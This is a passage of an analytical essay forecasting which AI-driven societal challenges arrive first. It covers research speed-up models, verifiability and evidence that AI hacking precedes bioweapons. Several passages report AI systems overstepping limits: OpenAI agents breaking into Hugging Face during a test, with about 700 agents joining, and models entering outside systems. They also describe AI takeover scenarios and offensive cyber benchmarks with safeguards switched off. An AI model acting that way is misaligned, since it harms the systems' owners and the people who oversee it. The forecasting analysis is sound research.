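# The likely order in which societal challenges arrive as AI speeds up research

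## What a forecast of the order of challenges says

If artificial intelligence does most of the work of scientific and technical research, problems that once looked decades apart could reach society within a few years of one another. One proposed order starts with cyberattack and mass persuasion and ends with nanotechnology and industry in space. Parts of this order appear in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post by a contributor to AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task). The blogger expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism does, thinks AIs could use superhuman persuasion before they have automated much of the economy, and expects the large-scale building of robots and factories to come after superintelligence. Putting nanotechnology and space industry last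 extends the post's order, since both seem to need machinery that must be built first.

A forecast of this kind ranks challenges by when they will arrive but gives no dates, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both accept it. If the forecast puts cyberattacks before pandemics, an AI-designed pandemic that struck before any serious wave of AI-run cyberattacks would count heavily against it. The forecast is also conditional on AI continuing to improve. If progress stops, or governments stop it, nobody will find out whether the order was right. "First" nearly always means "probably first", so a forecaster who gives cyberattacks a 60% chance of coming first also gives a 40% chance that something else will.

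### A century in a decade

Most of these forecasts draw on a thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper compresses the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The paper then applies the same compression to the future, so that the technology you would expect by 2125 arrives within ten years.

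They think AI will more likely than not bring this about in the decade after it matches human researchers. They reach this conclusion using a production function for research, an economist's formula that relates research effort to technological progress. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill called a century of progress in a decade a low estimate and said the decade might bring several centuries' worth.

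The order in which challenges arrive depends more on how uneven the speed-up is than on how large it is. If every process in the world ran ten times faster, the same challenges would arrive in the same order, in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, to advance much faster than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI might invent thousands of promising drugs, but each one would still have to go through human trials. MacAskill's example of a question that is especially hard to speed up is how early eating habits affect lifespan, because an ideal trial would take about 70 years.

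Human decision-making would hardly speed up. This is the same as technology advancing at its old pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Three explosions

Writers on the subject use "explosion" for three different accelerations.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI capability once AI does much of the work of improving AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, because designing machines is intellectual work. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI leads to better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. They expect the loops to start in that order, partly because training a new model takes about three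 months and building a new factory takes years.

A *technology explosion* is the broad speed-up of science and technology that abundant AI research labour would bring. The world has about ten million scientists today, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* considers what would happen if hundreds of millions of AI workers became as productive as those scientists. The phrase "a century in a decade" describes this explosion.

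An *industrial explosion* is rapid growth in physical production once AI-directed machines can build more machines like themselves. Today, a country that doubles its factories does not double its output, because it cannot also double its workers, but robots that build robots would remove that limit.

The people who have thought most about how far apart the three would fall disagree, and 80,000 Hours sorts them into two camps. One expects steady progress, then an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months in a world that otherwise looks much as it does now, and only afterwards an accelerating industrial explosion. The other, which includes more economists, expects all three to speed up together over five to twenty years. If the first camp is right, there would be a clear gap between what software can do and what factories can do, and challenges would tend to fall on one side or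 the other. If the second is right, the challenges would overlap, and the one forecast to come first might arrive only a few months before the next.

### What is being ordered

MacAskill and Moorhouse define *grand challenges* as developments whose handling significantly affects how well the future goes. (Their threshold is a change of 0.1% in the expected value of the future, on a scale from immediate extinction to the best civilisation people could build.) Their March 2025 list consists of takeover by AI systems; highly destructive technologies, including new bioweapons, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing (advanced nanotechnology that would build structures by placing molecules exactly); mechanisms that concentrate power; mechanisms that lock in one group's values; the treatment of AI agents and digital minds; the governance of space; new competitive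 pressures between companies and countries; disruption of the way people reason and decide what to believe; the chance of shared abundance, which they count as a challenge because society could miss it; and unknown unknowns. They arrange the list by theme. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, said that the challenges had no natural structure and that the two of them had gone back and forth over which to discuss first. Bioweapons and nanotechnology share a heading, although many forecasters would expect them to arrive years apart. Cyberattack has no heading of its own and appears in the paper as one route to a military seizure of power.

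### Three things a forecaster might date

The *capability date* for finding exploitable flaws in software is the day an AI system can first do it, perhaps inside a single company's data centre and before anyone has been attacked. The *challenge date* is when criminals or governments use such systems so widely, or so effectively, that hospitals, banks and ministries have to respond. The time between the two depends on who has access to the model, how soon a cheap imitation circulates, how many people want to break into systems, and how quickly software owners fix the flaws.

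The *decision window* is the period in which people can still influence how the attacks go. Software companies can use the same AI to check their own code and fix the flaws it finds. Its developers can give defenders access before anyone else. Organisations can retire machines that no one can fix.

The window depends on how long preparation takes, so it need not equal the time between the other two dates. Suppose attacks become serious twelve months after the capability date, and a hospital needs three years to replace its old equipment. The hospital had to start two years before any AI could find a flaw. A bank that can patch its systems in a week has nearly the whole twelve months after the capability date to start. Their windows close about three years apart, even though both face the same attacks.

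Even the capability date is ambiguous. *Cyborg periods*, an essay from the ACS research group, describes a stage in many fields when humans working with AI outperform both unaided humans and unaided AI. Chess and go each went through this stage before machines became dominant. A skilled attacker with an AI assistant may therefore find flaws well before an AI can find them alone, so a forecaster who gives a date for "AI hacking" should specify which of the two they mean. More broadly, the essay argues that there will probably be many such transitions, at different times in different fields, rather than the single transition people usually talk about.

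Two forecasters can agree on when every capability will arrive and still publish opposite orders, if one dates the capabilities and the other dates the challenges they cause. Suppose both expect AI to out-argue professional persuaders in January of some year and to find software flaws reliably that July. Both also expect attackers to start using the flaw-finder within six months, but think it will take two years from that first January before enough people get their news and advice through AI for machine persuasion to influence public debate. The forecaster who dates capabilities will put persuasion first, while the one who dates challenges will put cyberattack first, by at least a year. A reader who sees only the two lists will wrongly conclude that the forecasters disagree about what will happen.

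A similar problem already affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work. According to *What to do if you take AGI seriously* (2026), a forum post, the gap between outsiders who say the early 2030s and company insiders who say the late 2020s often arises because the two groups are predicting different things. Many outsiders mean AI that replaces human labour across the board, while insiders are often closer to meaning AI that can do remote office work competently.

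Space governance is another case where part of the decision window may close before the challenge arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats it as partly urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so norms that governments write now could still bind them when industry in space becomes possible. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on which problems researchers can safely leave until later, puts off most work on space governance because the big decisions will come when people have far more AI advice to draw on. The two agree that space industry comes late but differ over how much of the decision window closes early. The paper is more convincing on treaties, which take years to negotiate and are hard to reopen, but postponement looks sensible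 for questions such as how to divide up galaxies.

### Why anyone wants the order

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) makes the fullest case for studying the order of challenges. Early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools exist when later changes arrive. A plan made for one order can therefore be useless in another. If the economy transforms first, different people may be in government by the time AGI arrives, and AI will be a much bigger political issue than it is now. If AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, large-scale coordination that looks hopeless today might become feasible, and laying the groundwork for plans that depend on it would make sense.

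There is also a simpler reason. Only people alive before the first big change can prepare for it, but people alive after it can work on the later ones, with more AI help and a better view of what is coming. *Which questions can't we punt?* therefore concludes that strategy researchers should concentrate on the early period, which it defines as ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for this kind of research reaches a hundred times today's. The paper's guess is that this period will last five years, with a range of one and a half to fifteen. Following its advice requires some view of which challenges will arrive in that period.

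Plans for advanced AI have to assume some surrounding world, so it is hard to do without a forecast. A companion post to the Forethought article, also called *The first type of transformative AI?*, criticizes people's default of picturing the present with AGI added. That picture is also a forecast of order, because it assumes that nothing else important happens before AGI. Forethought calls it an implicit bet on a "silent" intelligence explosion, in which AI changes little until superintelligence suddenly appears.

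The article also suggests factors for a forecaster to consider. Two of them, what a change requires technically and how long a working technology takes to spread and reshape things, correspond fairly closely to the capability date and the challenge date, respectively. The others are how much money and attention are already going to a technology, whether the existence of one technology makes another likely, and whether somebody might deliberately push one ahead of the rest. Forecasters weigh these factors very differently, which has led to five views.

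The first view is that challenges needing only computation will come before those that need laboratories, factories or rockets. A more specific version is that cyberattacks will come first, with biological weapons some way behind. Others expect persuasion, and AI's effect on how the public reasons, to change society before any weapon does. A fourth group expects early economic upheaval and seizures of power by people who control AI, neither of which requires superintelligence. The last view is that nobody can forecast a useful order, either because everything may arrive almost at once or because the path depends on too many unknowns.

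## The case that challenges needing only computation come first

Thinking is the one input to research that AI could increase enormously in a short time. If laboratories and building sites stay much as they are, the challenges that require mostly thinking should arrive first. An AI can design, test and improve software that breaks into other software entirely within a data centre. But somebody has to grow a new pathogen, and a molecular factory would need machines that do not exist yet.

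The examples of slow research that MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours are slow for different reasons. The 70-year diet trial has to run for its subjects' lifetimes, a new drug needs human trials and a regulator's approval, and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took years to build.

Some medical research is slow because trials must follow people over a lifetime, but other delays come from rules that a government can change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the American approval of the first covid vaccine. The regulator's advisers met almost a month after Pfizer and BioNTech announced their final trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such a meeting. Someone making a weapon would skip that step. Much of what slows pharmaceutical research is there to protect patients, so the pace of that research is a poor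 guide to how quickly biological weapons would advance.

Some laboratory work also moves to computers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to match one year of its output. They expect simulations to replace many experiments in synthetic biology and materials science too. Where an experiment is unavoidable, they think it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing it well. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the measurements behind it. DeBardeleben (2026), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that abundant reasoning can get more out of existing data but cannot supply a measurement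 that nobody has made.

### A formula for uneven progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse's production function, in the version that allows for physical limits, is:

growth rate of A = α (C^γ × P^(1−γ))^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and the left-hand side is how fast it grows in proportion to that level. *C* is cognitive labour, from people or AI. *P* is everything physical that research uses, such as technicians' manual work, instruments and pilot plants. The constant α sets the overall productivity of research and cancels out when you compare two speeds.

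The exponent γ measures how much of research is thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, allows for researchers duplicating one another's results when they work at the same time. Doubling all the inputs therefore raises the rate of progress by only 68%. The exponent β, set at 2.4, represents ideas becoming harder to find, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same research effort produces less than a fifth of the growth it did before.

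They use the formula for the economy as a whole. If thinking were the only input, research effort would have to rise about 21.5-fold to immediately make progress ten times faster. With γ at 0.7 and no extra equipment, cognitive labour would have to rise about 80-fold. They expect AI to add far more than that, so they still forecast a century of progress in a decade despite physical limits.

The formula gives an order only when you apply it to separate fields. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose AI multiplies cognitive labour by 1,000 in three fields while their equipment stays the same. The immediate speed-up is 1,000 raised to the power γλ:

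- In a field that is almost all thinking (γ = 0.95), progress becomes about 137 times faster.
- In a field with the average mix (γ = 0.7), it becomes about 38 times faster.
- In a field that is mostly experiment (γ = 0.3), it becomes about 4.7 times faster.

These speeds would not last if cognitive labour then stopped growing. By the time technology in the average field had doubled, its growth rate would have fallen from 38 times the original to about 7 times. The illustration also gives all three fields the same λ and β, although ideas may run out sooner in some fields than in others.

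### When thinking cannot replace experiments

The formula makes a generous assumption, which is that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. A laboratory with one microscope could make discoveries as fast as you like if it hired enough theorists. Economists have a more flexible formula, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which lets you choose how easily one input replaces the other:

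research input = (γC^ρ + (1−γ)P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A lower ρ makes replacement harder. If ρ = −1 and equipment stays at its starting level of 1, research input can never exceed 1/(1−γ), however large *C* becomes. This limit is 20 times the starting level for the field that is almost all thinking, 3.3 times for the average field and 1.4 times for the experimental one. After the allowance for duplicated work, the greatest possible speed-ups are about 9.5, 2.5 and 1.3 times.

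The fields stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. The most computational field now advances 7 times as fast as the most experimental one, down from 29 times. None of the three fields would make a century of progress in a decade unless equipment increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would increase, because when experiments slow everything else down, people have a strong reason to pay for more of them, first by moving human workers into laboratories and later by building robots. That seems right over ten years but less certain over two, and the order of the earliest challenges depends on those first years.

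Evidence on how well thinking can replace physical inputs is thin, and much of it concerns AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on staff and computing spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. An elasticity above 1 means researchers can readily replace computing power, and one below 1 means the two have to grow together. The estimate was 2.58 when the physical input was raw computing power. It fell to roughly zero when the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

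Their data cannot show which result is right, because they include only 27 observations and rely on a guess at how much computing each company devoted to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not settle the question either. Its model assumes an elasticity of substitution below 1 between research tasks and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing for experiments holds back AI research.

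AI research is about as computational as any field, so Whitfill and Wu's question also shows how loose the phrase "needs only computation" is. Computation requires chips, which factories have to make, so a field that needs no laboratory can still wait years for data centres.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a ceiling on research speed that doesn't depend on equipment. Suppose 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, because each depends on understanding the last. Even if AI made the routine work instantaneous, science would go only ten times faster. If AI made the routine work ten times faster, science as a whole would speed up about 5.3 times. This ceiling would apply to mathematics as much as to chemistry, so it would weaken the case for expecting computational challenges first. But an AI that thinks faster than a person would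 get through the same sequence of insights sooner, unless it had to stop for an experiment between steps, in which case the limit would be physical.

### From fields to challenges

A ranking of fields by speed-up is not yet a ranking of challenges. Fields start at different distances from the dangerous invention, and an invention does nothing to society until someone has built it and put it to use. A rough formula for when a challenge arrives is:

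arrival time = (years of ordinary research still needed ÷ speed-up) + building time + adoption time

"Ordinary research" means research at today's pace. Adoption time runs from the first working version to the challenge date, when society has to respond. The table applies the formula to three cases. The research, building and adoption times are invented. The speed-ups come from the two calculations above and stay constant.

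| | Ordinary research needed | Building time | Adoption time | Arrival if thinking can replace equipment | Arrival if it mostly cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tool (γ = 0.95) | 4 years | none | 1 year | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Engineered pathogen (γ = 0.7) | 8 years | 6 months | 1 year | 1.7 years | 4.7 years |
| Molecular factory (γ = 0.3) | 50 years | 4 years | 3 years | 17.6 years | 45.3 years |

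If thinking can replace equipment, the research takes 11 days for the cyber tool and 11 weeks for the pathogen. The other two terms account for nearly all the delay, so making AI twice as good at finding software flaws would bring the cyber challenge forward by less than a week.

The order of those two challenges could therefore easily change. If the companies that own the cyber tool guard it well enough that it takes two years to spread instead of one, the pathogen arrives first, although biology is still the slower field. But if thinking mostly cannot replace equipment, the same delay still leaves the cyber tool more than two years ahead. Strict physical limits widen the gap between the dates, even though they make the speed-ups of different fields more similar, because each year's worth of research in a slow field then takes much longer. Someone who believes in strong physical bottlenecks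 should therefore be more confident that computational challenges come first.

The order also depends on how much research each challenge still requires. A challenge that needed only computation but was still 200 years of ordinary research away would take about 21 years at the capped speed, so the pathogen would arrive well before it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to set the pace of change more than AI's capabilities do. If they are right, adoption is the largest term in the formula, and ranking fields by speed-up would be a poor guide to which challenge society meets first. Adoption also differs between attackers and defenders. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that private companies might hand much of their work to AI quite quickly while governments lagged because of procurement rules and worries about data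 privacy. Criminal groups have no procurement rules, so the adoption term may be shorter for harmful uses than the record of ordinary business software suggests, and longer for the ministries that must respond.

### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest recent evidence of uneven progress comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in the field. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. One day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted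 the proof, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

That proof followed a year of other results. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It had used as many as 10,000 AI agents to find the solution. In October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had worked on about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that, according to OpenAI, an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by its commercial product ChatGPT Pro.

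DeBardeleben also describes progress on the lesser-known degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. Enthusiasts keep a public table of the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. By 7 October 2026, people had replaced records in the table 192 times that year, across 80 of the 126 entries. The table's history has gaps, and the timing alone does not prove that AI was responsible. Still, the table covers a whole small field, whereas the famous theorems could be hand-picked successes.

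The same sources report nothing comparable for laboratory work. AI was still peripheral to the physical work of the laboratory and field scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), who valued help with memory and record-keeping and mostly wanted the AI to stay in the background. *Infrastructure First* (2026), which argues for robotic laboratories, describes much of experimental science as manual and slow. In Google's tests, Co-Scientist, a system in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, produced proposals worth testing, but human experts chose which of them got laboratory time. This evidence supports an uneven speed-up, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is 3 or 30, because a count of theorems can't be compared numerically with the experiences of some working scientists.

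The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows that much of the delay can come after the research is finished. A computer could check the proof in a day, but a version in ordinary mathematical writing would run to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks drawing out the ideas will take years, according to *No. 035*, a roundup of news about AI in science (Torres, 2026). Mathematicians who want to understand why the hypothesis is true still have nearly all of their wait ahead of them.

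### Whether easy checking explains the pattern

Mathematics needs no experiments, and a computer can often check an answer immediately. AI may advance especially quickly wherever it can avoid the physical world, or wherever answers are easy to check, and the results of 2026 fit both explanations equally well.

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which Wei calls the "verifier's law". The ideal task has an answer everyone agrees on, and a computer can check each attempt in seconds, check many at once, and rank them by scores that closely track their quality. Modern training works by trial and error, so an AI can learn a huge number of useful lessons from such a task. Wei also uses diet as an example. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but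 finding out whether that is good for people would take years. MacAskill would say the trial is slow because it takes place in human bodies, and Wei would say the proposal is slow to check, but in this case the two explanations amount to the same thing.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) makes a related argument about training data. It traces AI's uneven abilities to mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour, such as monitoring one's own thinking and learning throughout life. An AI that learns from records of human behaviour would get little training in these functions. Much of the work the paper discusses needs no laboratory.

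Software offers a test, because the work all takes place on computers but varies a great deal in how easy it is to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looks at software engineering jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It estimates that by March 2026 AI had an even chance of completing such jobs when they would take a person between a month and several years. These were about 20 times longer than the jobs AI could manage in a widely used set of tests from the evaluation group METR, whereas the author had expected them to be about four times longer. The AI writes its own tests for the program and revises until the program passes, so early mistakes do little harm. The post describes much slower improvement on work that called for taste and judgement. Neither kind of work needs a laboratory, so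 the need for one can't easily explain such a large gap, and this favours the argument from checking.

However, an answer that is easy to check can still be hard to find. A blog post by Keles gives the example of breaking a large number into its prime factors, which can be extremely hard even though multiplying the primes together checks the answer. The same difficulty arises elsewhere in mathematics. Most of OpenAI's 4,000 problems are missing from its October results, and Torres relays *Quanta Magazine*'s observation that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took months of repeated work with an expert guiding the AI. A reliable checker was available throughout, but it did not replace the expert's judgement about what to try.

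The two explanations differ mainly on the challenges in the middle of the order. Both imply that attacks on software come early, because these attacks run on computers and the attacker can see at once whether they worked. Both also imply that a molecular factory comes late, because it would need new equipment and slow tests.

Chip design, for example, is nearly all done on computers, so it should speed up early if physical work is what holds AI back. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate it after software, partly because its specialists pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, which leaves little for an AI to train on, and partly because the final test of a design is a physical chip. Political strategy is a starker case. Planning a seizure of power requires no laboratory, but the planner finds out only once whether the plan was good, possibly years later, and luck affects the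 result. If the ease of checking results matters most, AI should become good at strategy well after it becomes good at hacking. Persuasion is only partly easy to check, since a company can measure within minutes whether a message changed someone's answer to a question, but it takes years to see whether a society has begun to reason differently.

Some laboratory work would come earlier than its need for equipment suggests if AI speeds up easily checked work first. A robotic laboratory that tests thousands of enzymes overnight, for example, gives an AI many clear results. DeBardeleben expects AI-run laboratories to do best where people can standardise the samples and procedures, and to help less with work that depends on rare observations or large facilities.

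For the next few years, ease of checking looks like the better guide to the middle of the order, because it explains the gap within software. But better training methods could later give AI good judgement in strategy or research without quick tests to learn from, and tasks that are now hard to check would then catch up with other computational work. Experiments would still take just as long, so physical bottlenecks deserve more weight in longer-range forecasts.

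## The case that cyberattack comes first and biological weapons later

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write AI 2027, gave three reasons in April 2025 for expecting AI hacking to come before AI bioterrorism. He said that AI was already improving especially fast at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that the world has more hackers than would-be terrorists.

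Coding ability matters because the tools used in cyberattacks are themselves software. AI companies train their models to write software because customers pay for it, and this training also makes the models better at hacking, whether or not the companies want that. They have no such commercial reason to train a model that can grow a pathogen.

Once AI can help people carry out a type of attack, how often it succeeds depends partly on how many people want to attempt it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people want to break into computers for money, 20 want to start an epidemic, and AI gives each a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. The hackers would succeed about 1,000 times a year, and the terrorists about once every five years.

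But one epidemic is enough to force society to respond, while it may take a thousand break-ins to do the same. In the same illustration, the chance that somebody starts an epidemic in the first year is 18%. Alexander allows for this, since AI 2027 takes no position on whether an early bioterrorist might get lucky with a little help from a mediocre model. He expects biological weapons to become a general problem later, perhaps after governments have written some rules in response to hacking.

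In AI 2027's darker ending, a bioweapon does not appear until 2030, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP). By then AIs run most of the economy and use the weapon themselves to kill nearly everyone, so 2030 is not a forecast of when AI could help a terrorist. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, the scenario's fictional leading company has a model in late 2025 that is a good hacker and could also offer terrorists substantial help with bioweapons. AI 2027 therefore puts the two capability dates close together, and Alexander's order is mainly about when the harm arrives.

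### Forecasts of hacking skill

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, made hacking predictions precise enough to score, using two measures. The first is Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The second is the "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need.

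| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours |

The numbers are for the best model inside the leading company, and the December 2024 figures were estimates of what AI could already do. Dean based the horizon on Cybench, whose hardest problem took the fastest human team 25 hours. But competition organisers choose problems that somebody can solve, while a real attacker might have to try about five approaches before one worked. Dean therefore divided by five and gave an AI that solves all of Cybench a horizon of five hours.

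The Cybench forecast was too cautious. In February 2026, ten months before Dean expected a perfect score, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the problems on the first try, on average, and all of them within 30 tries. Two earlier Claude models had scored 60% and 79% on the first try. The comparison is not exact, because Dean allowed only ten tries and Anthropic left out three of the 40 problems, but a first-try score of 93% makes it unlikely that the forecast had the right date.

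The horizon is harder to score because nobody measures it exactly as Dean does. The closest substitute comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures task length by the time a single expert would need and requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. The six longest tasks would each take an expert about 8 to 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

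Five experts who divided those tasks perfectly would need roughly 1.6 to 2.4 hours. A smooth curve between Dean's numbers for December 2025 and December 2026 gives a horizon of about 1.75 hours for May. AI had therefore at least kept up with the forecast on these tasks, and it may have been far ahead, because AISI had no harder tasks in that set. The conversion could understate or overstate AI's horizon. Real teams divide work badly, which would make the true horizon longer. But AISI's tasks are self-contained, and Dean's measure includes vaguer jobs that may be harder for AI, which would make it shorter.

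The speed of improvement is easier to compare. Dean's figures imply that the horizon doubles about every 4.6 months during 2026. In November 2025, AISI estimated that its own measure was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then above the faster trend.

Hacking has kept up with AI 2027's forecasts better than most of what the scenario predicted. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that overall AI progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but it was still unsure how well AI could hack without a human. If hacking stayed on or ahead of schedule while AI in general fell behind, Alexander was right to single it out. The steep part of Dean's table is still untested. Going from 24 hours to 400 in four months means doubling about once a month, which Dean expected only because AI would by then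 be speeding up AI research enormously.

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, against a small and weakly defended network. AISI then took five months to build a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, though an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using the models this way.

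### From tests to attacks

People were already using AI for serious hacking in 2025. Anthropic caught criminals using its models for extortion, and separately disrupted a partly automated espionage campaign that it attributed to a state-sponsored group. These were individual cases, but in autumn 2026 government agencies began to describe something broader.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used software that security professionals had developed to test their own defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

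The FBI warned on 5 December that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI now wants organisations to contain intrusions automatically and have a person approve payments. However, the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests, so outsiders cannot tell how much damage the campaigns did.

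Security researchers had also recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from about 700 to about 1,400.

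British officials were more cautious about exploitation. In early November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with discoveries of software flaws. Software makers found and fixed many of the new flaws themselves. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand in a month.

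AI systems have also broken into real organisations with no criminal involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. METR, an evaluation group, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems during tests, after a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. These incidents are poor evidence of what criminals can do with AI, since criminals may have weaker models, but they show that AI can hack real systems as well as simulated ones.

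### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited in the autumn, and judged that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. The difference was that the tools work quickly, search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

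Wide use of AI for cyberattacks can bring on a challenge date by itself, even if, as doubters of the cyber-first view could fairly argue, it only increases the amount of familiar cybercrime. An AI can find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Organisations that survived because nobody had bothered to attack them have lost that protection. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted roughly this, expecting AI to increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

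One week after its reassuring post, the NCSC published another, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two posts are compatible if they are about different AI systems. In the autumn, attackers were using whatever models they could get cheaply, while the Zero Energy results came from the best models in the world with their safeguards off. Criminals could therefore be some way behind the frontier, and the attacks of November 2026 would be weak evidence of what they will be able to do once they catch up.

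How long that will take is uncertain. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it estimated that other companies would need 6 to 18 months to match the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within weeks that GPT-5.5 had come close, completing AISI's simulated company attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks this comparison misled people. The early version of Mythos was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was much better at turning flaws into working attacks. The difference did not show up on some tests because both models scored near the maximum.

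Companies can restrict who uses the capability, so criminals do not get it just because a rival catches up quickly. But those restrictions seem more likely to give defenders a lead of months than years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) contains a forecast of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. If the worst attacks do not happen until 2028, there is some time for biological weapons to arrive first.

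### What the biology studies measured

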